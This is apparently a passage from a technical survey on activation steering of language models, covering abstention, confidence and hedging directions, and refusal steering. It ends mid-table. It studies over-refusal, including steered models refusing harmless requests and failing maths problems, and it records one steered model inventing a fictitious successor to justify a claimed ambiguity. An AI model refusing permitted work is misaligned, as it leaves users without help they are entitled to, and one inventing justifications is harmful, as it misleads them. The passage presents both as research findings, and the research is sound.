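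Steering with the best probe direction for "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points in Llama, compared with 44 for the mean difference. The two directions had nearly the same effect in Qwen (28 and 30 points) and the same effect in Gemma (18 points). The best probe for "unknown" was closer to the mean difference than the best probe for truthfulness was, which may be why it had a larger steering effect.

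Sadeghi and Becker found a larger gap between detection and steering when they moved directions between models with a linear map fitted on neutral text. Compared with the receiving model's own probe and steering direction, a transferred probe for "unknown" kept 89% to 96% of the advantage over guessing, while a transferred steering direction produced only 30% to 79% of the gain. Some of that loss may come from the map.

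### Steering only flagged questions

Detection and steering can use different directions, so a researcher can use a probe to decide which questions to steer and the mean-difference direction to steer them. Researchers have also used this kind of selective steering for safety refusals.

Sadeghi and Becker flagged a question if its probe score exceeded the 90th percentile of scores for correctly answered questions, which leaves about nine in ten of those questions unsteered. They also tried flagging questions by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer. Entropy is 0.33 if one token has a 90% probability and another has 10%, and 2.3 if ten tokens are equally likely.

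Under a rule set before the experiment, a gate succeeded if it kept at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and caused at most half of the loss on correct answers.

| Model | Gate | Gain kept | Cost paid | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Probe | 65% | 33% | No |
| Llama | Entropy | 90% | 46% | Yes |
| Qwen | Probe | 84% | 29% | Yes |
| Qwen | Entropy | 76% | 43% | No |
| Gemma | Probe | 95% | 80% | No |
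| Gemma | Entropy | 98% | 80% | No |

Steering Gemma without a gate lost only five correct answers, and both gates reduced this to four, so the failures in Gemma mean little. In Llama, the probe gate failed at every threshold tested. Neither gate was better in all the models, but entropy is easier to compute because it doesn't require training a probe on labelled questions.

The rule also doesn't show whether a gate is better than steering less. Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe gate with a weaker, ungated push that lost the same number of correct answers. The gate raised abstention on uncertain errors by 29 points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for the weaker push. It withheld about 7, 16 and 8 more wrong answers, respectively, without losing more correct ones. Gating helped in all three models, but the benefit was clear only in Qwen.

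Gating cannot solve the problem of confident errors, because it applies the same steering to flagged questions and none to the rest. The entropy gate flagged 63% to 88% of uncertain errors but only 22% to 41% of confident ones. To withhold more confident errors, a method would need a signal that distinguishes confident wrong answers from confident right ones.

*Dr. No* (2026) steers vision-language models with sparse autoencoder features and an optional gate. On three sets of mathematics questions from AbstentionBench, this steering gave Qwen3.5-2B the best harmonic mean, a combined score that is low if either part is low. Most of the gain came from unanswerable questions, especially in the sets where the unsteered model abstained least. *Dr. No* presents this as evidence that steering corrects overconfidence rather than raising abstention uniformly. However, those sets also had the most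 room for abstention to rise, so a uniform push toward abstention could produce a similar pattern.

### MERA and the size of the push

A gate either applies the steering vector at full strength or doesn't apply it at all. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), which also adjusts the strength for each input. Here "abstention" means that the method leaves the activations unchanged when it cannot make a confident correction, not that the model necessarily says "I don't know".

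MERA uses a probe that predicts from the activations how likely the model is to make an error. As *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes the method, it does nothing if the predicted error is below a threshold t. Otherwise, it adds the shortest vector v that brings the prediction down to t:

minimise ‖v‖² subject to predicted error at (x + v) ≤ t

If the probe computes the log-odds of an error as w·x + b, the solution above the threshold is

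v = (log(t/(1 − t)) − w·x − b)/‖w‖² · w

For example, let w = (0, 2), b = −1 and t = 0.5:

| Activation x | Predicted error | Push v |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 27% | None |
| (2, 1) | 73% | (0, −0.5) |
| (2, 2) | 95% | (0, −1.5) |

The push grows with the distance from the threshold, and both steered activations end at (2, 0.5), where the predicted error is 50%. MERA calibrates the threshold instead of having the researcher set the steering strength by hand.

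Hedström and colleagues report that MERA reduced errors more than existing methods across several datasets and model families, without making performance worse. The method guarantees a lower predicted error, but the model's actual error may not fall as much. It also steers along the probe's direction, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a weak way to steer truthfulness. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) notes that MERA is mainly designed for tasks with labelled answers and doesn't directly address open-ended text. MERA's reported gains are therefore better evidence for correcting answers than for choosing when to withhold them.

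### CASAL

A model can also learn the selective push during training. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, trained part of one layer to reproduce the effect of steering, so that nobody has to add a vector when the model is in use. CASAL stands for Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning, and it has three steps:

1. **Sort the questions.** The model answers each question ten times. A question is "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong. The method drops the rest.
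2. **Build the targets.** The team records the activations at the question's last token and computes d, the average for unknown questions minus the average for known ones. For a steering strength m, the target is x + m·d for an unknown question and x − m·d for a known one.
3. **Train part of one layer.** Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared distance between the layer's output and the targets. The new weights then replace the old ones.

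The targets push the two groups in opposite directions, so the gap between their averages becomes 1 + 2m times as long. The training loss doesn't include the words of any answer. It averages the error separately for known and unknown questions, so the larger group doesn't get more weight.

No one labels questions as known or unknown when the trained model is in use, so the layer has to infer this from the activations. If it could learn any function, the squared error would be lowest when it moved each activation by

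(2q − 1)·m·d

where q is the probability that the question is unknown, with both kinds weighted equally. A question with q = 0.9 would get 80% of the full push toward abstention, one with q = 0.5 would get none, and one with q = 0.1 would get 80% of the full push toward answering. In this ideal case, CASAL acts as a gate with adjustable strength, which an ordinary steering vector cannot do.

Yang and colleagues report that CASAL reduced hallucination by about 30% to 40%. By hallucination rate they mean the share of unknown questions that the model tries to answer, which is the opposite of its abstention rate on those questions. The fall depended on the dataset, from about 18 to 52 percentage points. These are results on test questions from a different source or group than the training questions, before and after training:

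| Trained on | Tested on | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions on which it abstained | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | TriviaQA, web | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA, group 1 | PopQA, group 2 | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
| TriviaQA | EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% | 95.8% → 95.8% |

CASAL was highly selective on PopQA, raising abstention by 51 points on unknown questions but by only 1 point on known ones. Accuracy on known questions also fell. Accuracy and abstention on these questions add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably covers only the questions that the model answered. If so, right answers fell from about 75 to 68 per 100 known questions, while wrong answers rose from 7 to 13. Most of the lost right answers therefore became errors, which an over-abstention rate would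 not count.

In another comparison, accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1% on PopQA, but barely changed on TriviaQA and rose slightly on EntityQA. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues report that adding a vector during generation reduced hallucination about as much as CASAL but lowered accuracy on known questions.

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved similar reductions in several tests, so CASAL's clearest advantage is that it needs less data and computation. With 640 training examples, it matched or outperformed fine-tuning methods that used 12,800, and it required less than a thirtieth of the computation per token. It also generalised better from TriviaQA to EntityQA than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned model abstained on 29.8% of known questions in EntityQA.

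The tests used questions with short factual answers, and the sorting step excludes questions that the model gets right four to six times out of ten. These are the hardest to classify as known or unknown, so CASAL may be less selective on a set that includes them. The averages combine confident and uncertain wrong answers, so they don't show whether CASAL withholds the confident ones, which an ordinary steering vector mostly leaves unchanged.

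## Can steering change how cautious an answer sounds?

Instead of withholding a doubtful answer, a model can give it with a warning. Researchers have steered three kinds of warning:

| Output | Less cautious | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | It came out in 1813. | It probably came out in 1813, though I'm not certain. |
| Stated confidence | 1813. Confidence: 95 | 1813. Confidence: 60 |
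| Remark about ambiguity | It came out in 1813. | If you mean the novel and not the film, it came out in 1813. |

The answer is the same in every cell because the model writes the hedge and the year as separate tokens. Suppose steering raises the probability of "probably" from 5% to 60%. It might also lower the probability of 1813 from 80% to 60% and raise the probability of 1811 from 10% to 20%. A model that always picks the most probable token would then add "probably" but still answer 1813.

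The model generates each word based on the words before it, so a hedge or remark that comes before the answer can change the answer, but a confidence rating that comes after it cannot.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, for example, 70% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

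expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In this invented example, a model gives ten answers and six are right. Readers take a plain answer to mean 90% confidence, "probably" to mean 60%, and "I'm not sure, but" to mean 30%.

| Wording | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten plain | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
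| "Probably" on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on five at random | 3 of 5 plain, 3 of 5 hedged | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| "I'm not sure, but" on five mostly wrong answers | 5 of 5 plain, 1 of 5 hedged | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

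Saying "probably" every time gives perfect calibration, but the reader learns only that the model is often wrong, not which answers to check. After a few replies, the word adds nothing. Random hedges don't help at all. In the last row, a reader who checks only the five hedged answers finds all four errors. More hedging therefore helps the reader when it falls mostly on wrong answers, even if the calibration error is not the lowest possible.

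To measure whether hedges are well calibrated, researchers need to know how people read them. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 10,000 uncertain replies written by four language models and paid people to rate the confidence of each from 0 to 100. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings, and it was typically off by about 7 points, compared with 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. But the team kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings, discarding those far from the average, so ordinary readers probably disagree more than the 7-point error suggests.

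They used the small model to score hedges in answers to SimpleQA, first with a plain question and then with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain:

| Model | Calibration error, plain → told to hedge | Discrimination, plain → told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 → 0.63 | 0.47 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.70 |

The instruction helped all three models, though their calibration remained poor. Some of the gain in discrimination may come from abstentions, which Tao and colleagues counted as answers with zero confidence. Steering should be judged against this instruction, which takes almost no effort to use and needs no access to activations.

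### Verbal uncertainty as a direction

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* distinguishes verbal uncertainty, which is how much doubt the wording conveys, from semantic uncertainty, which is how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. To measure verbal uncertainty, the team had a language model score it in several answers to each question and averaged the scores. If a question asks for a city, semantic uncertainty is zero when every answer names the same one, however it is worded, and high when the answers name many different cities.

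To find a direction for verbal uncertainty, the team prompted Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to express uncertainty when answering three sets of factual questions. They ranked the questions by how hedged the answers were. They then took the mean activation at the last token of the most hedged questions, subtracted the mean for the least hedged, and scaled the result to length 1. Adding this direction at several layers made the wording more uncertain in all three models, and subtracting it made the wording more certain. A direction from one set of questions also worked on the other two.

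However, the two groups contain different questions. Models probably hedge more on obscure subjects, so the direction may reflect how obscure the subject is as well as how the answer is worded. The most hedged group probably also includes "I don't know" replies, because the scoring treats them as highly uncertain, so the direction probably mixes hedging with abstention.

The team did not apply the same push to every question. They first used both kinds of uncertainty to predict which answers were likely to be wrong, then steered only those, with a strength of

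m = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty

Both terms range from 0 to 1, and the method sets negative values of m to 0 and caps large positive ones. For example, m is 0.6 if a model's answers vary a lot (0.8) but sound confident (0.2). If the answers vary little (0.3) but sound doubtful (0.5), the difference is −0.2, so m is set to 0. The method can therefore add caution where it is missing but never removes unnecessary hedges.

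### Fewer confident errors, more abstentions

Steering reduced confident errors, meaning wrong answers with little verbal uncertainty, by about 30% on average. The table gives each outcome as a share of all questions, averaged over the three question sets. Hedged errors were rare before steering.

| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Right answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
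| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

The aim was to make answers express uncertainty, not to make the model withhold them. But in Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points while hedged errors rose to only 3.4%. The other 6.7 points, or two thirds of the fall, were wrong answers the model no longer gave. That share was about the same in Mistral, but only 37% in Qwen and 44% in the larger Llama. Much of the benefit in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral therefore came from abstention, as one would expect if the steering direction mixes abstaining with expressing uncertainty.

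The remaining plain answers became somewhat more reliable. About 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right before steering, and at most 68% of its plain answers were right afterwards. The exact figure depends on how many right answers also gained a hedge, but the average verbal uncertainty of right answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The added caution was informative, in the sense used in the calibration example, because it fell mostly on wrong answers. A reader who trusted every plain answer would still be misled about a third of the time.

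Part of the improvement came from selecting which answers to steer rather than from the direction. The team repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors, applied to the same flagged answers at the same strengths:

| Questions | Confident errors without steering | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
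| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The random vector produced about 75% of the reduction on TriviaQA, but 36% and 40% on the other two sets, so the direction clearly mattered on those two.

Because sampling several answers to every question is slow, the team also tried probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty from the question's last token, before the model answers. Confident errors fell less with these estimates than with sampling, to 22.3%, 28.5% and 29.7% on the three sets. On PopQA, the verbal uncertainty of right answers rose to 0.39, compared with 0.20 with sampling. Whether the extra hedges are informative therefore depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate, since a poor one adds hedges to answers that don't need them.

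### A contrast within one question

A numerical rating is easier to compare with accuracy than a hedge, because nobody has to judge how confident the words sound. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered such ratings in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They avoided comparing easy questions with hard ones by computing the contrast separately for each question:

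1. Ask the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it can solve a problem, without solving it. Repeat this with 11 versions of the prompt, ten of which add a note about how confident to be.
2. Sort the 11 activations for that problem by the rating the model gave. Keep those with ratings above 75 and those with ratings below 25.
3. Subtract the average of the low group from the average of the high group.
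4. Average these differences over all problems that have at least one rating in each group.

Because both groups contain the same problem, its topic and difficulty cancel. The notes in the prompts do not cancel, although Miao and Ungar state that the method also controls for how the prompt is framed. One note describes the model as "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, while another tells it to trust its reasoning. Low ratings will mostly follow notes of the first kind, so the vector can include the difference between the notes. It may partly represent an instruction to sound confident rather than the model's own assessment.

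The vector had a large effect. They scaled it to the usual length of the activations and multiplied it by strengths from −0.75 to 0.75:

| Model | Questions | Rating at −0.75 | Without steering | Rating at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 60.2 | 64.1 |

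The small change for Qwen on TruthfulQA shows that the same strength can have different effects on different kinds of questions. Vectors computed only from mathematics problems also changed ratings on trivia and general knowledge questions, and vectors from the base models worked in the instruction-trained versions. In the instruction-trained Llama, a strength of −0.75 lowered the average rating from 87.8 to 11.4.

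### Bringing the rating closer to accuracy

Moving every rating up or down cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so Miao and Ungar next chose a steering strength for each question. They had each model attempt every problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it succeeds from activations recorded before it answers. On separate validation questions, they measured the average rating at strengths from −2 to 2. For a new question, they used the strength whose average rating matched the probe's estimate. If the probe predicts 40% and a strength of −0.3 gives an average rating of 40, the method uses −0.3.

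On mathematics problems, this greatly reduced the expected calibration error, here in percentage points:

| Model | Unsteered rating | Prompting method (SteerConf) | Steered rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

SteerConf combines confidence ratings from prompts that range from cautious to confident. It made calibration worse in Llama, and steering vectors outperformed it in all three models.

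The probe supplies the information about accuracy, though, and steering only makes the model state it. The comparison does not include printing the probe's estimate next to the answer, which would require no steering. The result is therefore good evidence that researchers can control the rating precisely, but not that steering makes a model better at judging itself. The steered rating is also an average of 50 samples, so the single rating a user would normally see is likely to be less accurate.

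In Qwen, the probe directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The mean-difference directions had a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. Steering the rating in these combined replies also lowered accuracy. The final method therefore generates the rating in a separate run, so steering it doesn't change the answer.

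### Where the rating forms

Some of the researchers who steered Gemma toward abstention also studied when a model computes its confidence rating (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* compares two possibilities: the model assesses its answer only when asked for a rating, or it does so as it finishes the answer and stores the result.

The experiments mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and a request to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering could not change the answer because it was already in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini checked the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably" and found none, so the vectors cannot simply represent hedges in the answers.

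The team computed directions from high-confidence and low-confidence trials and added them at one position and layer at a time. They ran 200 trials per condition. The average rating without steering was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Position in the prompt | Effect on the rating | Most effective layers |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the answer | None | |
| Last token of the answer | Clear | |
| Line break after the answer | Clear | 21–25 |
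| Next token after the line break | None | |
| Colon before the rating | Clear | 30–35 |

The model has not yet read the request for a rating when it reaches the line break, so the effect of steering there supports the idea that it has already stored an assessment of the answer. However, the prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before. This might itself lead the model to assess the answer, so the experiment does not prove that models assess every answer they write.

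Copying activations between trials gives stronger evidence that the line break carries information about confidence rather than details of the answer. When the team copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, the rating fell, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between trials with similar confidence had much less effect. The effect was largest at layer 26.

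Kumaran and colleagues then blocked some tokens from using information from others. In a short prompt that asked for a single digit, blocking the final colon from using information from the line break changed the rating in about 21% of trials. Blocking it from using information from the question and answer changed the rating in about 10%, no more than a control did. Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the rating. These percentages are modest, and the researchers consider this the main route but probably not the only one.

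The stored assessment also contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38% more. The ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and a discrimination of 0.71, so they were a useful but far from perfect guide to correctness. The main results held with numerical ratings, other question sets and Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker in Qwen.

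In these experiments, the vector acts many tokens before the rating, so its effect is less likely to be purely superficial than an effect on an opening phrase. The experiments do not show that the vector would make ordinary answers more hedged, because the model replied only with a confidence level.

### Ambiguity in a clear question

A model can also sound cautious by pointing out that a question has several meanings. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for directions that produce such judgments. They used 907 pairs, each with an ambiguous sentence and a clarified version. For example, "John and Anna are married" could mean that they are married to each other or to other people, and the clarified version adds "to each other". For each of four types of ambiguity, they computed a mean-difference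 direction (ambiguous minus clear).

They then asked models whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". A good direction should affect ambiguous sentences more than clear ones, which they expressed as

selectivity = average shift on ambiguous sentences − average shift on clear sentences

Each shift is the difference in log-odds between steering toward ambiguity and steering away from it. If the shift is 3 on ambiguous sentences and 2 on clear ones, selectivity is 1. Selectivity can therefore be positive even when steering also affects clear sentences. The team describes the selective effect as weak, and they chose each model's layer to maximise it, which tends to inflate the measured value.

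In one example, a model was asked a clear question. It had to choose the current Dalai Lama's birth year from four options, explain its reasoning, mention any ambiguity, and rate its confidence from 0 to 5.

| Steering | Remark about ambiguity | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The question has no ambiguity | 1935 | 5 |
| Toward ambiguity | The question is slightly ambiguous | 1935 | 4 |
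| Away from ambiguity | The question has no ambiguity | 1935 | 5 |

The word "current" already identifies the person. The steered model's output supported its claim of ambiguity with an invented successor, supposedly chosen in 2011 and born in 1965, which was another of the options. The answer was still correct, but because the error was in the explanation, an evaluation that scored only the answer and the confidence rating would miss it.

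A second example was less clear. All three replies explained "Maria spilled the beans" as revealing a secret, and the unsteered one already mentioned the literal meaning. Nikas and colleagues offer these replies as illustrations and make no claim about their quality.

Steering alone improved calibration only a little. On multiple-choice questions, it slightly reduced Llama 3.3 70B's overconfidence, and the model's stated confidence ratings stayed close to those of the unsteered model. On open questions from AmbigQA, steering reduced a version of the calibration error from 0.543 to 0.458, but a score for overlap with the correct answers also fell, from 0.554 to 0.504. The calibration error was based on the probability of the answer's words, which readers don't see. Fine-tuning that encouraged changes along the ambiguity directions lowered the error to 0.090. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it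 to 0.127, so most of the improvement did not depend on those directions.

### Four categories of uncertainty

Ambiguity is only one reason for caution. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, divide uncertainty into four categories and give each its own direction. They wrote a prompt to bring out each one:

| Category | Prompt | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | How many issues a year does a "biweekly" newsletter have? | The word can mean twice a week or every two weeks |
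| Incompleteness | Under-16s pay half price and Sam paid £14. What is the full fare? | Sam's age is missing |
| Conflicting evidence | A manual gives one torque for a bolt and a service bulletin gives another. Which is right? | The sources disagree |
| General uncertainty | What is the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8? | No such triangle exists |

The team built these directions from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, whereas the other directions in this section come from contrasting prompts or replies. They sorted the words into the four categories and estimated, for each word, which direction at a given layer would make the model more likely to write it. For each category, they then subtracted the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the doubt words. They adjusted the four resulting directions to lie at right angles to one another, so the separation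 between the categories is partly a product of the method.

The directions carry information about errors. In three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters, the team combined how strongly the activations pointed toward doubt with how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. The combined score had a discrimination of 0.711 between right and wrong answers, compared with 0.673 for the spread alone.

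The steering evidence is more limited. The team added one direction at a time in Qwen3.5-27B, at layers 32 to 54 of 64, while the model read the question. The strengths were 3% to 17% of the activations' length. In another test, they steered 50 tokens in the middle of the model's reasoning. They report that steering can make the model hesitant and less confident even on simple questions, but they give individual examples rather than rates over a set of questions.

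Because the directions come from words for doubt, adding them should make such words more likely. The examples therefore cannot show that the model became less certain of its answer. Hesitation on simple questions also only adds words, since the model would usually have answered them correctly. Testing whether the four directions can inform a reader would require steering along each one on questions with a known problem and on matched questions without it, then counting how often the model named that problem in each group.

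## What does refusal steering do to harmless requests, and can its side effects be limited?

Steering adds the same vector to every input, so a push toward refusal affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose that a model computes a score w·x from its activations x and refuses a request if the score is 5 or more. After steering, the score is

w·(x + m·r) = w·x + m·(w·r)

The last term does not contain x, so every score rises by the same amount. In this invented example, w·r is 1, so each score rises by m.

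| Request | Should the model refuse? | Score | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week of meals | No | 0 | 1 | 5 (refuses) |
| Explain how vaccines work | No | 1 | 2 | 6 (refuses) |
| Get rid of wasps in a shed | No | 3 | 4 | 8 (refuses) |
| Make a realistic prop knife for a play | No | 4.5 | 5.5 (refuses) | 9.5 (refuses) |
| Pick the lock of a front door | Yes | 4.2 | 5.2 (refuses) | 9.2 (refuses) |
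| Forge a prescription | Yes | 7 (refuses) | 8 (refuses) | 12 (refuses) |

Without steering, the model wrongly answers the lock-picking request. A steering strength of 1 corrects this but also makes the model refuse the question about the prop knife. Adding 1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 5 to 4, so it doesn't change the order of the requests. Because the prop knife question scores higher than the lock-picking request, any constant addition that makes the model refuse the lock-picking request also makes it refuse the prop knife question. At a strength of 5, the model even refuses to plan meals.

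Real models are less regular, because their later layers can respond differently to the same steering vector. But refusals of harmful and harmless requests also rose together for all 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, and Arditi and colleagues made 13 models refuse harmless instructions by adding a constant vector to their activations.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured the damage on XSTest's safe questions, many of which sound dangerous, and on two sets of mathematics problems. The table compares each model before and after they added a refusal direction to every input:

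| Model | Safe questions answered | GSM8K problems solved | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% → 4.0% | 81% → 65% | 45% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.2% → 71.6% | 96% → 1% | 67% → 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.0% → 6.0% | 79% → 0% | 44% → 0% |

The steering was strong enough to make the models refuse nearly every harmful request, so weaker steering would probably have done less damage. The threshold example also doesn't explain why Qwen still answered most of the dangerous-sounding questions but solved almost none of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which should be much further from the threshold. Steering may have made it refuse the problems or disrupted its reasoning, but accuracy alone doesn't show which.

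### Reducing over-refusal

Researchers also steer models to refuse fewer harmless requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested what else this changes in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five ways of finding a direction. Two were the mean difference and the weights of a classifier, and the other three were:

- **Supervised steering vector:** a vector trained to make the wanted replies more likely.
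- **ReFT-r1:** a vector trained both to separate wanted from unwanted behaviour and to make the wanted replies more likely.
- **Partial orthogonalization:** a direction for false refusals, minus the part of it that lies along the direction for justified refusals.

For example, if the false-refusal direction is (3, 4) and justified refusals lie along (1, 0), partial orthogonalization keeps (0, 4). In the main comparison, Goyal and Daumé adapted the other four methods by adding refusals of harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour.

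| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Improved with four of the five methods in every model |
| General ability | Knowledge, mathematics and fluency | Mostly unchanged |
| Related behaviour | Refusing plainly harmful requests | Mostly preserved, with some losses |
| Robustness | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | Weakened in all four models |

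On PHTest, which also supplied examples for the directions, the mean difference raised the share of requests answered from 84% to 92% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 68% to 100% in the smaller Llama. It also raised Qwen's share from 52% to 86% on ORBench, a separate and harder dataset.

The supervised vector was the exception, lowering the larger Llama's share on ORBench by 21 percentage points and cutting Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, from 62% to 33%. Goyal and Daumé counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, so a garbled reply would count as a success. This matters most for Qwen with the supervised vector, which also made its text much less fluent.

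Robustness declined even when the method was designed to preserve justified refusals. Goyal and Daumé suggest that disguised harmful requests produce activations close to those of harmless ones, so steering the model to answer harmless requests more often also affects how it responds to the disguised harmful ones. The threshold example has the same problem in reverse. Goyal and Daumé's evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in Qwen, which makes their explanation plausible but does not establish it.

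They found a similar pattern when they steered models to follow a supplied passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training. Steering helped the models do this, and their answers to questions without a passage stayed accurate, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily. Testing steered models only on familiar kinds of input can therefore miss side effects unrelated to safety.

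### Conditional steering

A constant push can't change the order of requests, but a method that steers only some of them can. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, which uses one vector to decide when to steer and another to cause the refusal:

x' = x + m·r if the prompt meets the condition, and x' = x otherwise

1. **Find the refusal vector.** They combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 refusing or complying openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, from which they took the first principal component.
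2. **Find the condition vector.** They did the same with 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories and an equal number of everyday instructions from Alpaca, averaging the activations over all of a prompt's tokens.
3. **Choose the condition.** A search picked the layer and the similarity threshold that best separated the two groups of prompts.
4. **Steer.** If a new prompt's similarity to the condition vector falls on the harmful side of the threshold, the method adds the refusal vector for the rest of the reply.

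On 450 harmful and 500 harmless new prompts, CAST greatly raised the first refusal rate and barely changed the second:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, for example to make the model refuse prompts that contain hate speech or ask for a legal opinion. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could restrict a health assistant to health questions. This restriction worked better when the allowed subject differed more from the other subjects.

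The harmless test prompts and the harmless examples for the condition vector both came from Alpaca, so the test could not show how CAST treats other harmless requests. In a study by Sheng and colleagues, CAST reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero in all three models, which they attribute to CAST classifying the problems as malicious. With CAST, the models still answered 76% to 94% of XSTest's safe questions, so a test of over-refusal that includes only dangerous-sounding questions would have missed the failure.

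Sheng and colleagues were comparing CAST with their own method, as was a later team that reproduced the failure, and another configuration might do better. An obvious change to try is adding mathematics problems to the harmless examples. Still, the failure is too large and consistent to dismiss as a minor tuning problem.

Later methods change the signal that triggers steering or what happens after it. For models that don't rely only on attention, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a probe to check each prompt once for harm, then adds a separate mean-difference direction throughout the reply. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) adds a refusal direction to prompts classified as harmful and removes it from those classified as harmless, mainly to help with languages that have little training data. Steering both groups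 can also reduce over-refusal, but it makes classification errors more serious, because it could weaken the model's existing tendency to refuse a harmful request misclassified as harmless.

### A push that depends on the input

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose, replaces the yes-or-no condition with a matrix D that computes a different push for each input:

x' = x + m·D·x

Training chooses D so that D·x is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. For an example in two dimensions, suppose that harmless prompts have activations such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), a harmful prompt has (2, 1), and r = (1, 4). A matrix that multiplies r by the second number satisfies both aims:

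| Activation x | Push D·x |
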